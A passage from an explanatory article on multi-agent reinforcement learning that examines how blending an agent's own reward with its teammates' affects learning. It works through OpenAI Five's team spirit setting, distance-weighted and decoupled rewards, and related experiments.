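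The 2020 comparison also includes no PPO-based methods, such as MAPPO, which uses a central critic, or independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent learns on its own. MAPPO's performance jumped on one harder StarCraft map after a change of baseline, which suggests that a ranking that includes such methods can depend on a training detail that doesn't change any agent's objective. By 2024, Amato listed MAPPO and QPLEX among the methods more widely used than Weighted QMIX, and the September 2026 edition of Amato's broader introduction describes both value-based and policy-gradient methods as widely used.

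## What did OpenAI Five's team spirit setting do?

COMA and value decomposition keep the reward weights equal. When OpenAI built OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, it trained each agent mostly on its own reward at first, then raised the weight on its teammates' rewards through a setting called team spirit.

In Dota 2, a team of five players wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Heroes fight along the lanes, kill small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps, and knock down enemy towers. Kills bring gold and experience, which make a hero stronger for the rest of the game.

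OpenAI Five used five copies of one network to control its five heroes (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The network learned with PPO by playing against itself and its older versions. Each hero made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none.

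### The blend and its weights

Let $\rho_i$ be hero $i$'s individual reward, $\bar\rho$ the average of the five heroes' individual rewards, and $\tau$ the team spirit, a number from 0 to 1. Each hero trains on

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

At 0, a hero's objective includes only its own reward. At 1, all five heroes train on the team average. That average contains a fifth of the hero's own reward, so the reward weights are

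$$r_i = (1 - 0.8\,\tau)\,\rho_i + 0.2\,\tau \sum_{j \ne i} \rho_j$$

The five weights add up to 1 at every setting, so team spirit redistributes the team's rewards among the heroes without changing the total. Willis and colleagues use the same scheme, with a hero keeping a share $s = 1 - 0.8\tau$ of its own reward.

| Team spirit | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's reward | Teammate's weight relative to own | What teammates must gain for a hero to give up 1 | Noise from teammates, relative to own |
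|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no gain is enough | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 12.7 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 6 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 2.25 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last column compares the variance that the four teammates add to a hero's reward with the variance of the hero's own part, assuming that the five individual rewards are independent and have equal variance. The rewards of heroes who fight side by side aren't independent, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

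At a team spirit of 0.5, a hero counts each teammate's reward only a sixth as much as its own, so the midpoint is not an even split. Most of the increase in that relative weight comes near the top of the range, as does most of the noise from teammates' rewards. Between 0.8 and 1, the variance from teammates' rewards goes from slightly less than that from the hero's own reward to four times as much.

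The take/assist game has two players, so the team's average reward is half the total. If B is always ready, A's blended reward is $3(1-\tau) + 1.5\tau = 3 - 1.5\tau$ for taking and $(1-\tau) + 2.5\tau = 1 + 1.5\tau$ for assisting. The two are equal at $\tau = 2/3$. Below that value, A takes, although assisting would earn the team 2 more. If B is ready only 80 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.77.

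The value of $\tau$ at which A switches from taking to assisting also depends on team size. With $n$ players, of whom only A and B earn anything, A assists a ready B when $\tau$ is above $n/(n+1)$. For a team of five, that threshold is about 0.83, so A would still take at a team spirit of 0.8.

### Which rewards the setting affected

Berner and colleagues' reward function listed 21 events and states. For ten of them, such as gaining gold or dying, only the hero concerned received the reward. For the other eleven, including wins and destroyed towers, all five heroes received the full reward.

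Team spirit changed only the solo rewards. It had no effect on rewards that every hero received in full, because the average of five equal numbers is the same number. Even a hero trained at a setting of 0 received the full reward for the team's towers and victories.

| Event | Who is paid at a setting of 0 | Hero concerned, at 0 / 0.3 / 0.8 / 1 | Each teammate, at 0 / 0.3 / 0.8 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
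| Winning the game | all five | 5 at every setting | 5 at every setting |
| Destroying an outermost tower | all five | 2.25 at every setting | 2.25 at every setting |
| Gaining 100 gold | one hero | 0.60 / 0.46 / 0.22 / 0.12 | 0 / 0.04 / 0.10 / 0.12 |
| Dying | one hero | −1 / −0.76 / −0.36 / −0.20 | 0 / −0.06 / −0.16 / −0.20 |

Raising the setting therefore also made a hero's own gold worth less relative to towers. Destroying an outermost tower is worth as much to a hero as 375 of its own gold at a setting of 0 and 1,875 at 1, so at 1 a hero gives up much less reward by leaving its creeps to join an attack on a tower.

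Some kinds of self-sacrifice don't need team spirit. Even at a setting of 0, a hero that dies to bring down an outermost tower loses 1 in reward and gains 2.25, leaving aside the gold that its killers collect and the time it spends out of the game. But at a setting of 0.3, a hero that dies to save a teammate loses 0.76 and gains only 0.06 from the teammate's survival. The loss and gain are equal only at a setting of 1, where any further benefit to the team makes the rescue worthwhile.

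Berner and colleagues also reduced the rewards as the game went on, because heroes late in a game are so strong that they earn far more of everything. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, so after 40 minutes gold and deaths counted for 13 percent of their listed value. The reward for winning, which all five heroes share at any team spirit setting, therefore mattered increasingly toward the end, and team spirit mattered less.

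### Negative weights on the enemy

Berner and colleagues also subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. The subtraction puts a weight of $-0.2$ on each enemy hero's reward. Team spirit doesn't change that weight, because blending leaves the enemy team's average unchanged.

OpenAI's first account of the system (2018) explains that the subtraction keeps agents from finding situations that are good for both sides. Two teams that left each other alone and collected gold would otherwise both earn high rewards, but the subtraction cancels their gains. *Hokoff* (2024), a collection of game data for reinforcement learning, describes the same subtraction in the mobile game Honor of Kings.

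A hero's actions affect what its enemies earn, so the enemy average isn't a baseline. At a team spirit of 0.3, reducing an enemy's reward by one unit is worth 0.2 to a hero, while increasing a teammate's by one unit is worth 0.06. The two are worth the same at a setting of 1, but at every lower setting a hero gains more by hurting an enemy than by helping a teammate by the same amount.

### Raising the setting during training

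OpenAI's 2018 account describes a version from June 6 of that year that had beaten several amateur teams. The developers had raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over its training. Gershgorn (2018), in the Quartz article *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, reported that the heroes at first acted selfishly and stole kills from one another, then began to work together as the setting rose. Brooke Chan, an engineer on the project, said that they "start caring more about team fighting, and saving one another".

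This is the most direct description of a change in behavior, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the heroes were also getting better at the game and the developers were raising the discount factor in the same run. They trained two later systems on different schedules. The time horizon in the table is the step length divided by $1-\gamma$, which is roughly how far ahead rewards count.

| Training run | Team spirit | Time horizon | Result |
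|---|---|---|---|
| Version of June 2018 | 0 to 1 | 67 to 444 seconds | beat amateur teams |
| Main run, June 2018 to April 2019 | 0.3 to 1 | 60 to 840 seconds | beat the world champions |
| Rerun, 2019 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 180 to 360 seconds | beat the main run's final version in over 98 percent of games |

The developers changed the network, game rules and settings many times during the main run. For the Rerun, they trained a new network from scratch with the final code and a simpler schedule. On day 13, they began raising team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 over a day or two, and a week later they lengthened the horizon. They had planned to raise team spirit to 1, but the Rerun passed the main run's skill before then, and they stopped.

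Rerun never trained on the full team reward, yet it played better than the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions. This doesn't show that a team spirit of 0.8 is better than 1, because Rerun used the final version of the game from the start, while the main run had to adapt to about twenty major changes. The two runs also ended with different horizons and learning rates.

Berner and colleagues tested team spirit in isolation only in short runs covering early training. They measured skill with TrueSkill ratings and compared how soon each run reached a given rating. On their scale, random play scores 0, their hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. A difference of 8.3 points means the stronger player wins about 80 percent of games.

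Up to a rating of 125, the run with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest. Runs at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the run at 0.5 was ahead at ratings of 150 and 175. This fits Berner and colleagues' explanation for starting with a low team spirit: a hero learning to fight gets a clearer signal if its reward doesn't depend on what four other inexperienced heroes are doing. The evidence is thin, however, because they lacked the resources to repeat every run in their early-training experiments, and four identical runs differed by about 2 points.

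A rating of 175 is also far below 254. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that a setting of 1 is best later in training because it optimizes the reward they care about. This is plausible, since at any lower setting a hero at the end of training would still pass up some choices that help the team.

### When a selfish start can hurt

Starting with low team spirit assumes that what the heroes learn while they are selfish will still be useful when they share rewards. That is likely for skills such as aiming or landing the killing blow on a creep. The assumption can fail when the team needs two agents to change their behavior together.

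Suppose A starts the take/assist game by assisting half the time and B is ready 20 percent of the time. If both learn from the team reward from the beginning, following their slopes at the same speed, they reach the reward of 5. If training instead starts at a team spirit of 0, assisting earns A 2 less than taking, so A assists less and less. B gains from being ready only while A still assists, and by the time A has stopped, B is ready 45 percent of the time.

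If the designer now raises the setting to 1, assisting earns the team $1 + 4 \times 0.45 = 2.8$ and taking earns it 3. A therefore keeps taking, B has no reason to improve, and the team stays at 3. The agents were following exact gradients, so the low setting had no harmful noise to remove, and it led them to an outcome that full sharing from the start would have avoided.

This depends on B's starting point. If B had started at 50 percent, it would have reached 75 percent before A stopped assisting, and A would have resumed once the setting rose. Dota heroes practice many skills at once and face varied situations, so they may be less prone to such traps than two agents with two actions each. The example shows only that raising the setting gradually doesn't guarantee that agents avoid these traps.

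### A random setting and a dropped weapon

Early on, the developers tried drawing the team spirit for each game at random from a list of four values, and gave the network the chosen value as an input. They hoped that mixing selfless and selfish games would encourage the heroes to explore different styles, an idea close to Baker's random reward weights. After a short period, they decided it wasn't helping and turned it off.

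The network received the setting as one of four lists of 128 learned numbers. Removing an input from a trained network was difficult, so after the experiment the developers left one list in place permanently. Much later, a team member found that replacing its numbers with zeros improved the system, which then won about 55 percent of its games against the unaltered version. Random changes to the same numbers always made it worse, and Berner and colleagues don't know why zeros helped.

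They suspect that training missed this improvement because it raised the chance of winning but left the total of the listed rewards about the same. Even at a team spirit of 1, when the heroes fully share one objective, that objective is a sum of rewards for gold, health, towers and other things, and winning is only one part of it.

The Divine Rapier is a powerful weapon that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where any ally or enemy can pick it up. When the developers reproduced the main run with all the final items available, the heroes got worse against reference opponents as they began to use the Rapier. With it banned, they kept improving. This problem had not appeared in the main run, where the developers added the weapon in November 2018, after team spirit had reached 1.

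Berner and colleagues tentatively suggest that rewards become more variable when an expensive weapon changes hands, so the network can't learn to predict them reliably. The reward weights support part of this. If a teammate picks up the weapon, the kills and gold it brings go to the teammate. At a setting of 0.3, the old owner loses nearly all the benefit, while at 1 it loses nothing, because a transfer within the team leaves the average unchanged. But losing the weapon to an enemy hurts the team at any setting. The main run's heroes were also much more experienced when they first encountered the weapon, which could explain the difference just as well.

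### What observers saw

People who played against OpenAI Five often described it as selfless. William Lee, a professional commentator known as Blitz, lost to the June 2018 version on a team picked from the audience and said, "It feels like five selfless players that know a good general strategy." OpenAI noted that the heroes repeatedly gave up their own safest lane to control the enemy's, and let support heroes, which human teams usually leave short of resources, have a lot of early gold and experience.

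At the 2019 match against the world champions, OpenAI also let people play alongside the system. OpenAI quoted Sheever, a Dota presenter who had the hero Viper on her team, as saying "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". The network had trained only in teams of its own copies, and OpenAI wrote that it was surprised by how well the heroes cooperated with humans.

High team spirit would favor behavior like this. With equal weights, a hero gets the same reward whichever teammate collects the gold from a kill, so the gold can go wherever it will help the team most. But the observations aren't specific enough to identify the cause. A longer time horizon also favors giving up a safe lane, which loses gold now but brings control of the map later. OpenAI cited the heroes' willingness to trade gold for map control as a sign that they were planning far ahead. Berner and colleagues also found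 that the later system took risks with badly wounded heroes more readily than humans do, and a teammate could easily mistake a calculated risk for a sacrifice.

The 2018 version of OpenAI Five gave support heroes an unusually large share of the gold early on. As training went on, Berner and colleagues saw the system concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. Both patterns are compatible with a high team spirit, since under equal weights only the team's total matters, and the system has to learn how best to divide the gold.

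Staying together was not always good teamwork. At one stage, the heroes tended to move as a group of five along a single lane and fight whoever they met, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources of the other two lanes. To discourage this, the developers randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes during training and penalized it for leaving them, though a later experiment suggested this made little difference.

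### Other sources of the teamwork

Besides rewards, the heroes shared parameters and saw nearly the same observations, since Dota shows each player whatever a teammate can see. A hero could therefore follow its teammates' positions, health and recent spells without any messages. The 2018 version had no communication channel between the networks, but the final version combined part of each hero's processed observations with those of the other four.

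Berner and colleagues also trained a system only on winning or losing. This reward is the same for all five heroes, so team spirit would have had no effect. The system learned much more slowly than the one with detailed rewards, but it reached a rating of 155, well above the hand-written program. It played poorly early in its games, but it learned to coordinate fights near the end of them without a blend of individual and team rewards. The slow learning can't be attributed to full sharing alone, because the reward also came only once per game.

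Scale also contributed to OpenAI Five's success, so a smaller project that copied its team spirit schedule could get different results. After the system lost two games to professionals in August 2018, the developers trained it for much longer, and OpenAI credited its victory over the world champions to eight times as much training compute. Each update also averaged over one to three million time steps, which reduces the noise that full reward sharing adds.

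### Later uses of team spirit

In *Megaverse*, Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021) tested the blend on 3D tasks for teams of two and four agents, with three training runs per condition. They raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps and compared these agents with ones trained only on their own rewards.

Team spirit made no difference or hurt performance in most of the tasks. Adding agents helped in two of them, finding an object in a maze and collecting scattered objects, but team spirit reduced the scores. Agents can do well in those two tasks while ignoring one another, so sharing rewards added noise without correcting much.

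The exception was a task in which agents stack boxes into a tower. A box placed at height $h$ earns $2^h$, so a box at height 5 earns 32 and one at height 1 earns 2. Someone has to place the low boxes, but each agent earns more if another agent does it. Trained on their own rewards, two agents did about as well as one, and four did worse, because they competed for rewards. Team spirit encouraged cooperation and improved results for both team sizes.

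This is the clearest published evidence that blending individual and team rewards can itself turn competition into cooperation. It came from a task where one agent's gain could get in the way of the team's. But Petrenko and colleagues compared a rising team spirit setting only with a setting of 0, not with full sharing from the start. Their result therefore supports sharing rewards in such tasks, but gives little evidence on whether raising the share gradually is the best way to do it.

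Other developers have adopted the formula without testing it. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021), which presents a game world for training many agents, uses it as an example of a custom reward, "as proposed by OpenAI Five". In this example, an agent that dies loses 1, and the team's part of the reward is minus the fraction of the team that is dead. A weight named after team spirit blends the individual and team parts.

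Recent work on language models has mostly skipped the gradual increase in team spirit. Zarov and colleagues and Jha and colleagues share rewards fully from the first update, which is equivalent to starting with a team spirit of 1. In *s$^3$*, Jha and colleagues run eight teams on each problem, and the training signal for every word a team's members write is how far that team's score was above or below the average of the eight.

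Zarov and colleagues also cite older results that favor full sharing. On the StarCraft benchmarks, agents with a shared policy, trained by ordinary PPO on the team reward alone, matched methods with counterfactual baselines and value decomposition. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, agents trained on a team reward learned to divide the work. These agents had the same basic design as OpenAI Five, with one set of parameters for the whole team, and they learned to cooperate without a selfish phase first.

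## Is it better to count some of the teammates' reward than all or none?

OpenAI Five's developers raised the weight on teammates' rewards during training because they wanted heroes that would eventually play for the team. A designer with that aim uses a partial weight as a temporary aid to learning and should judge it by how well the trained team does on its full reward. Other designers want agents to keep a partial weight permanently. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) gives the example of drivers on a shared road, who fall between selfish and social because each must avoid endangering the others. In that case the partial weight is the goal, so the highest possible total reward isn't the measure of success.

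Nearly all the experiments in this section measure the team's total reward, so they test whether partial weights help agents earn more for the team, even when the weights stay fixed throughout training. An intermediate weight tends to do better than all or none when what is good for an agent is mostly good for its team, or when agents that share all their reward fail to divide up the work. It tends to do worse when the team needs an agent to give something up for one teammate.

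### How a fixed weight changes the goal and the noise

Give an agent's own reward a weight of 1 and each teammate's a fixed weight $w$, so that the agent trains on

$$r_i + w \sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

Suppose an agent gives its teammates' reward a weight of $w$, and an action lowers its own reward by $c$ and raises its teammates' total reward by $b$. The action helps the team when $b$ is more than $c$, but the agent gains only when $wb$ is more than $c$, so it chooses wrongly when $b$ is between $c$ and $c/w$. At $w = 0.5$, it refuses to help unless its teammates gain more than twice what it loses, and at $w = 0.9$, unless they gain more than 1.11 times as much. It also wrongly takes actions that raise its own reward by $c$ and lower its teammates' by $b$ when $b$ is in the same range. If a task has no choices in that range, a partial weight leaves the best behavior unchanged.

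A lower weight also changes the noise. Suppose that the rewards of $n$ agents vary independently and by the same amount, and that one of an agent's actions raises its own reward by $a$ and its teammates' rewards by $b$ in total, compared with the alternative. The number of attempts the agent needs to tell the two actions apart is then proportional to

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,w^2}{(a + wb)^2}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both positive, the number of attempts needed is smallest when $w$ equals the action's average effect on one teammate divided by its effect on the agent. In a team of five, suppose the action adds 2 to the agent's reward and 0.5 to each teammate's. The best weight is then 0.25. Full sharing needs 56 percent more attempts than this, and a weight of zero needs 25 percent more. The agent learns the same action in all three cases, so lowering the weight does not reduce the team's reward.

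Now suppose the action lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and still raises each teammate's by 0.5. The agent can't learn to take it unless $w$ is above 0.5. Above that, the signal gets clearer as the weight rises, and learning takes 2.6 times as many attempts at a weight of 0.75 as with full sharing. When an agent's interests conflict with the team's, a partial weight can therefore both give it a worse goal and slow its learning.

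### Weights that shrink with distance

In a network, a designer can lower the weight according to how far away a teammate is. Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, followed up the earlier work on traffic lights and trained each agent on

$$\sum_j \alpha^{d_{ij}}\, r_j$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between agents $i$ and $j$, so that distant rewards, which are harder to predict, count less.

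They simulated a grid of 25 junctions, 28 junctions in Monaco, and lines of eight cars that had to keep a steady distance while one car caught up or the whole line slowed down. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 1 with six training methods, three of which had agents exchange learned messages with their neighbors.

| Task | Best $\alpha$ without messages | Best $\alpha$ with messages |
|---|---|---|
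| Grid of junctions | 0.9 to 0.95 | 1 |
| Monaco junctions | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Cars, catching up | 1 | 1 |
| Cars, slowing down | 0.8 to 0.9 | 1 |

Messages pass information about distant junctions along the network, so agents that receive them can predict the team's reward and mostly do best when they count all of it. In both traffic tasks, the best method used messages and an $\alpha$ of 1. Its average cost in Monaco was 226, against 359 for the best method without messages. In the car tasks, a method without messages did best. A lower $\alpha$ thus partly made up for what the agents couldn't see, but in traffic, letting them see more worked better.

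Every method did best with an $\alpha$ of at least 0.8. Chu and colleagues explain that the discounted task has to stay close to the real one. Even at 0.9, junctions at opposite corners of the grid weight each other's rewards by only 0.43, so an agent may refuse to help the far corner when the benefit there is up to 2.3 times its own loss. A high $\alpha$ doesn't fix a reward that leaves out something important. In Monaco, some agents with messages deliberately blocked short entry roads to keep cars off the network. This lengthened queues only slightly, which the reward counted, but it also increased delays, which the reward ignored.

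Ignoring distant teammates does little harm if an agent's influence fades with distance. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies networks in which agents interact only locally. It presents a method, and the computation it requires depends on the size of the neighborhood within $\kappa$ links of an agent. The method finds a policy whose distance from a stationary point of the team's objective (where small changes bring no further improvement) is at most proportional to $\rho^{\kappa+1}$, for some $\rho$ below 1. If $\rho$ is 0.5, each additional link halves that bound.

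### Dropping the teammates an agent cannot affect

Some teammates' rewards only add noise to an agent's updates, because nothing the agent does changes them. Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, remove those rewards and keep the rest at full weight. They define an agent's relevant set $R_i$ as the agents whose expected future reward depends on agent $i$'s current action. The update for agent $i$ becomes

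$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \sum_{j \in R_i} \big(Q_j - b_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where $Q_j$ is agent $j$'s expected future reward and $b_{ij}$ is a baseline. If agent $j$ is outside the set, $Q_j$ is the same whichever action agent $i$ takes. It is then a valid baseline for itself, and subtracting it leaves zero. If the relevant set is right, the expected update is exactly that of the full team reward. Fixed weights and distance-based weights carry no such guarantee, because they shrink the rewards of teammates whom the agent does affect.

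Freed and colleagues use a factory to illustrate why an agent might count only some of its teammates' rewards. One robot puts wheels on a conveyor belt, another puts car bodies on it, and a third earns a reward for assembling them. The first two robots can ignore each other's rewards, but both must count the third's. The teammates whose rewards an agent should count can also change from moment to moment, for example when two cars approach the same junction.

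In the take/assist game, A's reward is the same whether B is ready or idle, so B can train on its own reward alone. B's reward depends on whether A assists, so A has to count B's reward in full. The correct weights therefore differ between the two agents.

The guarantee covers only the average update, not the noise. Suppose A assists half the time, B is ready half the time, and the designer subtracts each training signal's average from it. The variance of B's updates is then 0.25 with the team reward and 0.5 with B's own reward. A earns less exactly when B has a chance to earn 4, so adding A's reward evens out the total. Freed and colleagues' baseline takes the teammates' actions into account, which would remove the difference here. In most tasks, teammates' rewards don't offset one another this closely. If 24 agents form three groups of eight, each agent affects only its own group, and their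 rewards vary independently, dropping the other groups' rewards removes two thirds of the noise.

The designer rarely knows the relevant sets, so Freed and colleagues estimate them from the critic. Their critic uses attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each agent's input. They drop a teammate's reward from an agent's training if the critic gives the agent's action a weight below 0.01 when estimating that reward. They start the threshold at 0 and raise it over the first 15,000 episodes, because the weights mean little until the critic has learned something. If a teammate's reward is wrongly dropped, the agent has no reason to avoid harming that teammate.

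Most tasks had five training runs per method. In one task, 30 agents formed pairs, and each agent's reward depended on how much closer its partner got to a goal. Agents trained only on their own rewards made no real progress, since nothing they did affected those rewards. Agents trained with decoupling learned faster and did better than agents trained on the team reward, and late in training their gradient estimates had less than a tenth of the variance. COMA learned fastest in this task but was unstable.

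In another task, agents crossed a square without bumping into one another. When a collision penalized the two agents involved, agents trained selfishly learned fastest at first, but their results later collapsed. When a collision instead penalized everyone except those two, selfish training did poorly. Decoupling slightly beat the team reward in a group of eight where every collision affected all the others. Its lead was much larger when there were three groups of eight and each agent could ignore two of the groups.

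Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, combined decoupling with PPO and tested it on seven tasks, including three StarCraft battles, with five runs each. The best version didn't keep or drop each teammate's reward but multiplied it by the attention weight, so it is another partial weighting, with weights that come from the critic. Only one competing method beat it, on one task. The proof doesn't cover this version, because the weights can be fractions even for teammates whom the agent affects. For tasks with a single team reward, Kapoor and colleagues divide that reward among the agents in proportion to attention, as a rule of thumb. They also warn that decoupling may not speed up learning when most agents affect most others.

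A simpler rule worked in a navigation task in which agents act at different times. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) compared four reward structures. The one with the highest success rate and the fewest collisions on average rewarded an agent once for reaching its goal and shared rewards only among agents active at that moment.

### Making it easier for two agents to rely on each other

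In a stag hunt, two players can each earn a safe 1 by foraging, or earn 2 each if both hunt. A player that hunts alone loses. Suppose it loses 2. A selfish player should then hunt only if it is more than 75 percent sure that its partner will. With the weights that Peysakhovich and Lerer use, $1-\alpha$ on the player's own reward and $\alpha$ on its partner's, the required confidence is

$$p^* = \frac{3 - 3\alpha}{4}$$

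At $\alpha = 0.5$, where a player's own reward and its partner's count equally, hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts more than 37.5 percent of the time. Two players that each expect the other to hunt half the time will forage if they are selfish and hunt if they share. A player that shares also counts the loss to a partner left to hunt alone, which makes foraging less attractive.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that when either player has a higher $\alpha$, the two end up hunting together from a wider range of starting points. In their experiments with pairs, making one agent share was almost as good as making both share. With five agents arranged in a star, making only the central agent share greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When all five were connected to one another, making one agent share had little effect.

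Sharing rewards failed in a game where each of five players chooses how much effort to make, loses some reward for making it, and receives a benefit that depends on the lowest effort in the group. The players coordinated poorly even when all five shared and the benefit was large. If one player makes no effort, extra effort by another helps nobody, however much weight the players put on each other's rewards.

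These experiments compared only $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so they show that full sharing can beat selfishness but don't test partial sharing. The formula suggests that in this game every increase in $\alpha$ up to 0.5 helps. Peysakhovich and Lerer also point out that when only one agent shares, a selfish partner may exploit it in a game with conflicting interests, and that the agent would do better acting selfishly if its partner doesn't adapt.

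### Dividing the work of cleaning a river

The best evidence for an intermediate weight comes from the river game, in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean the water. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, put six agents in three teams of two. They trained each agent on a mixture of its own reward, its team's average and the average of all six:

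$$\psi\, r_i + \phi\, \bar r_{\text{team}} + \omega\, \bar r_{\text{all}}, \qquad \psi + \phi + \omega = 1$$

They tried 21 mixtures with eight runs each. Fully selfish agents earned the least of all.

| Own reward / team / all six | Average reward per agent | Behavior in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 230.3 | four clean, two pick over 700 apples each |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 305.5 | two clean, four pick about 600 each |
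| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 299.4 | two clean, four pick about 600 each |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 249.8 | fewer than two clean full time, the four main pickers collect just over 400 each |

When the six agents shared all reward equally, four of them cleaned the river, although two were enough. Each cleaner earned enough from its share of the two pickers' apples to keep cleaning. Adding a weight of 0.2 on an agent's own reward doubled what it earned from each apple it picked, from a sixth of the apple's reward to a third. This led two of the cleaners to switch to picking, while the other two still earned enough from the pickers to keep cleaning. With a weight of 0.4 on the agent's own reward and the rest on its team of two, too many agents stopped cleaning.

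The fully sharing agents trained on the same total that Radke and colleagues measured, so they fell short because they failed to learn, and better credit assignment might also have fixed that. Radke and colleagues suspect that credit becomes harder to assign as more agents share. The behavior in the table comes from single runs. If four agents picked 600 apples each, the average across all agents would be 400, well above the reported 305.5, so other runs presumably divided the work less well.

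With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, another agent's apple is worth 0.4 times as much to an agent as its own. Guo and colleagues tried ratios of one quarter, one half and three quarters in their version of the river game, and their gain over full sharing was largest at one half. So two groups with different implementations found similar best weights. But in Guo and colleagues' game of giving away tokens that gain value, agents needed full sharing, and reducing it hurt performance more than in the other games. The benefit of a gift goes to one teammate, so a lower weight on teammates' rewards directly reduces the incentive to give.

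Radke and colleagues also tested 25 agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where an agent that cooperates gives up some reward so that its partner gains more. In this game, more cooperation always raises the total reward, and there is no work to divide. Full sharing did as well as possible, so no mixture could improve on it. When agents shared reward only within teams of five, the payoffs gave them a reason to defect in eight of the nine settings, yet they learned to cooperate in five of those eight.

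### Mixing the team's goal with a preferred way of acting

The individual part of a mixed reward doesn't have to be a payoff from the task. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compare their agents to musicians who have their own tastes but play for one audience. Agent $k$ trains on

$$\alpha_k R_{\text{team}} + (1 - \alpha_k) R_k$$

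where $R_k$ rewards it for acting in the way it prefers. They derived how large $\alpha_k$ must be for the team's best outcome to remain an equilibrium. If an agent gains 1 on its own preference by deviating and the team reward falls by 4, $\alpha_k$ must be above $1/(1+4)$, or 0.2.

In one experiment, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10-by-10 grid, and the team received a reward only at the end of an episode. Durugkar and colleagues searched for the best weights with 34 trials. In the best set, the weights on the team reward ranged from 0.09 to 0.35, and the predators caught the prey in 17.7 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest baseline took. In a second experiment, four agents each played a note and had to form valid chords. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations are valid. The best weights on the team reward ranged from 0.49 to 0.98, and the agents scored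 more than three times as high as agents trained on the team reward alone.

These large gains are weak evidence of how much an agent should count its teammates' rewards. The researchers took the predators' preferences from four existing policies, three of which could already catch the prey. The individual reward so worked much like a demonstration, which is valuable when the team reward arrives only once per episode. Choosing the best of about 30 trials also favors lucky ones. In the predator task, though, an intermediate weight beat the pure team reward even when the preference was for random actions, which a good demonstration can't explain.

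Durugkar and colleagues let the weights differ between agents. A small game in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why that can matter. The team does best if two agents choose positions a certain distance apart, and each agent weights two guiding rewards that pull toward $+1$ and $-1$. With the same weights for both agents, the best possible team return is $-1.5625$. Giving each agent its own weights raises it to $-1.5$, but swapping those weights between the agents lowers it to $-1.75$, worse than the best common weights. Different weights therefore help only if they match what each agent has to contribute. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has each agent learn such weights during training and adjusts them by their effect on a fixed team goal, so the individual weights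 serve only as guidance.

### Lowering the individual weight during training

In their packet-routing task, Mao and colleagues tested two individual rewards. One covered only the links attached to a router, and the other covered every link that the router's traffic could pass through, which is roughly a hand-written relevant set. They added each to the team reward and compared a constant weight with one that shrank toward zero during training.

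| Training reward | Simple network | Medium network | Complex network | All 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team only | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 |
| Attached links only | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| All reachable links only | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Team plus attached links, constant | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Team plus reachable links, constant | 8 | 9 | 3 | 20 |
| Team plus attached links, fading | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
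| Team plus reachable links, fading | 9 | 9 | 5 | 23 |

The figures are the numbers of runs that converged. The mixtures clearly did better than both the team reward and the individual rewards. With fading, 43 of 60 runs converged, compared with 36 of 60 with constant weights, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In principle, fading has the advantage that the routers finish training on the team's objective, but it was harder to get working. The algorithm learned from stored experience, which included rewards computed earlier in training with a higher individual weight. Results depended on how much experience the algorithm stored and how fast the weight fell, so Mao and colleagues recommend the constant mixture as the easier choice.

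### Credit in teams of language models

Giving teammates' rewards a partial weight requires each agent to have an individual reward, which can be awkward for language models. For example, *s³* rejects the average reward, which encourages a team's members to solve the problem separately and then argue toward a consensus. According to *Avalon-M1*, few researchers train every language model in a team on the unchanged shared reward. Most either train only the planner or estimate each agent's contribution.

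*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines three signals with fixed weights: whether the team succeeded, an estimate of the agent's own contribution, and the quality of its tool calls. The contribution estimate uses the Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds across the groups it could join. Tool-call quality is a separate goal, so weighting it too heavily could favor tidy tool use over right answers.

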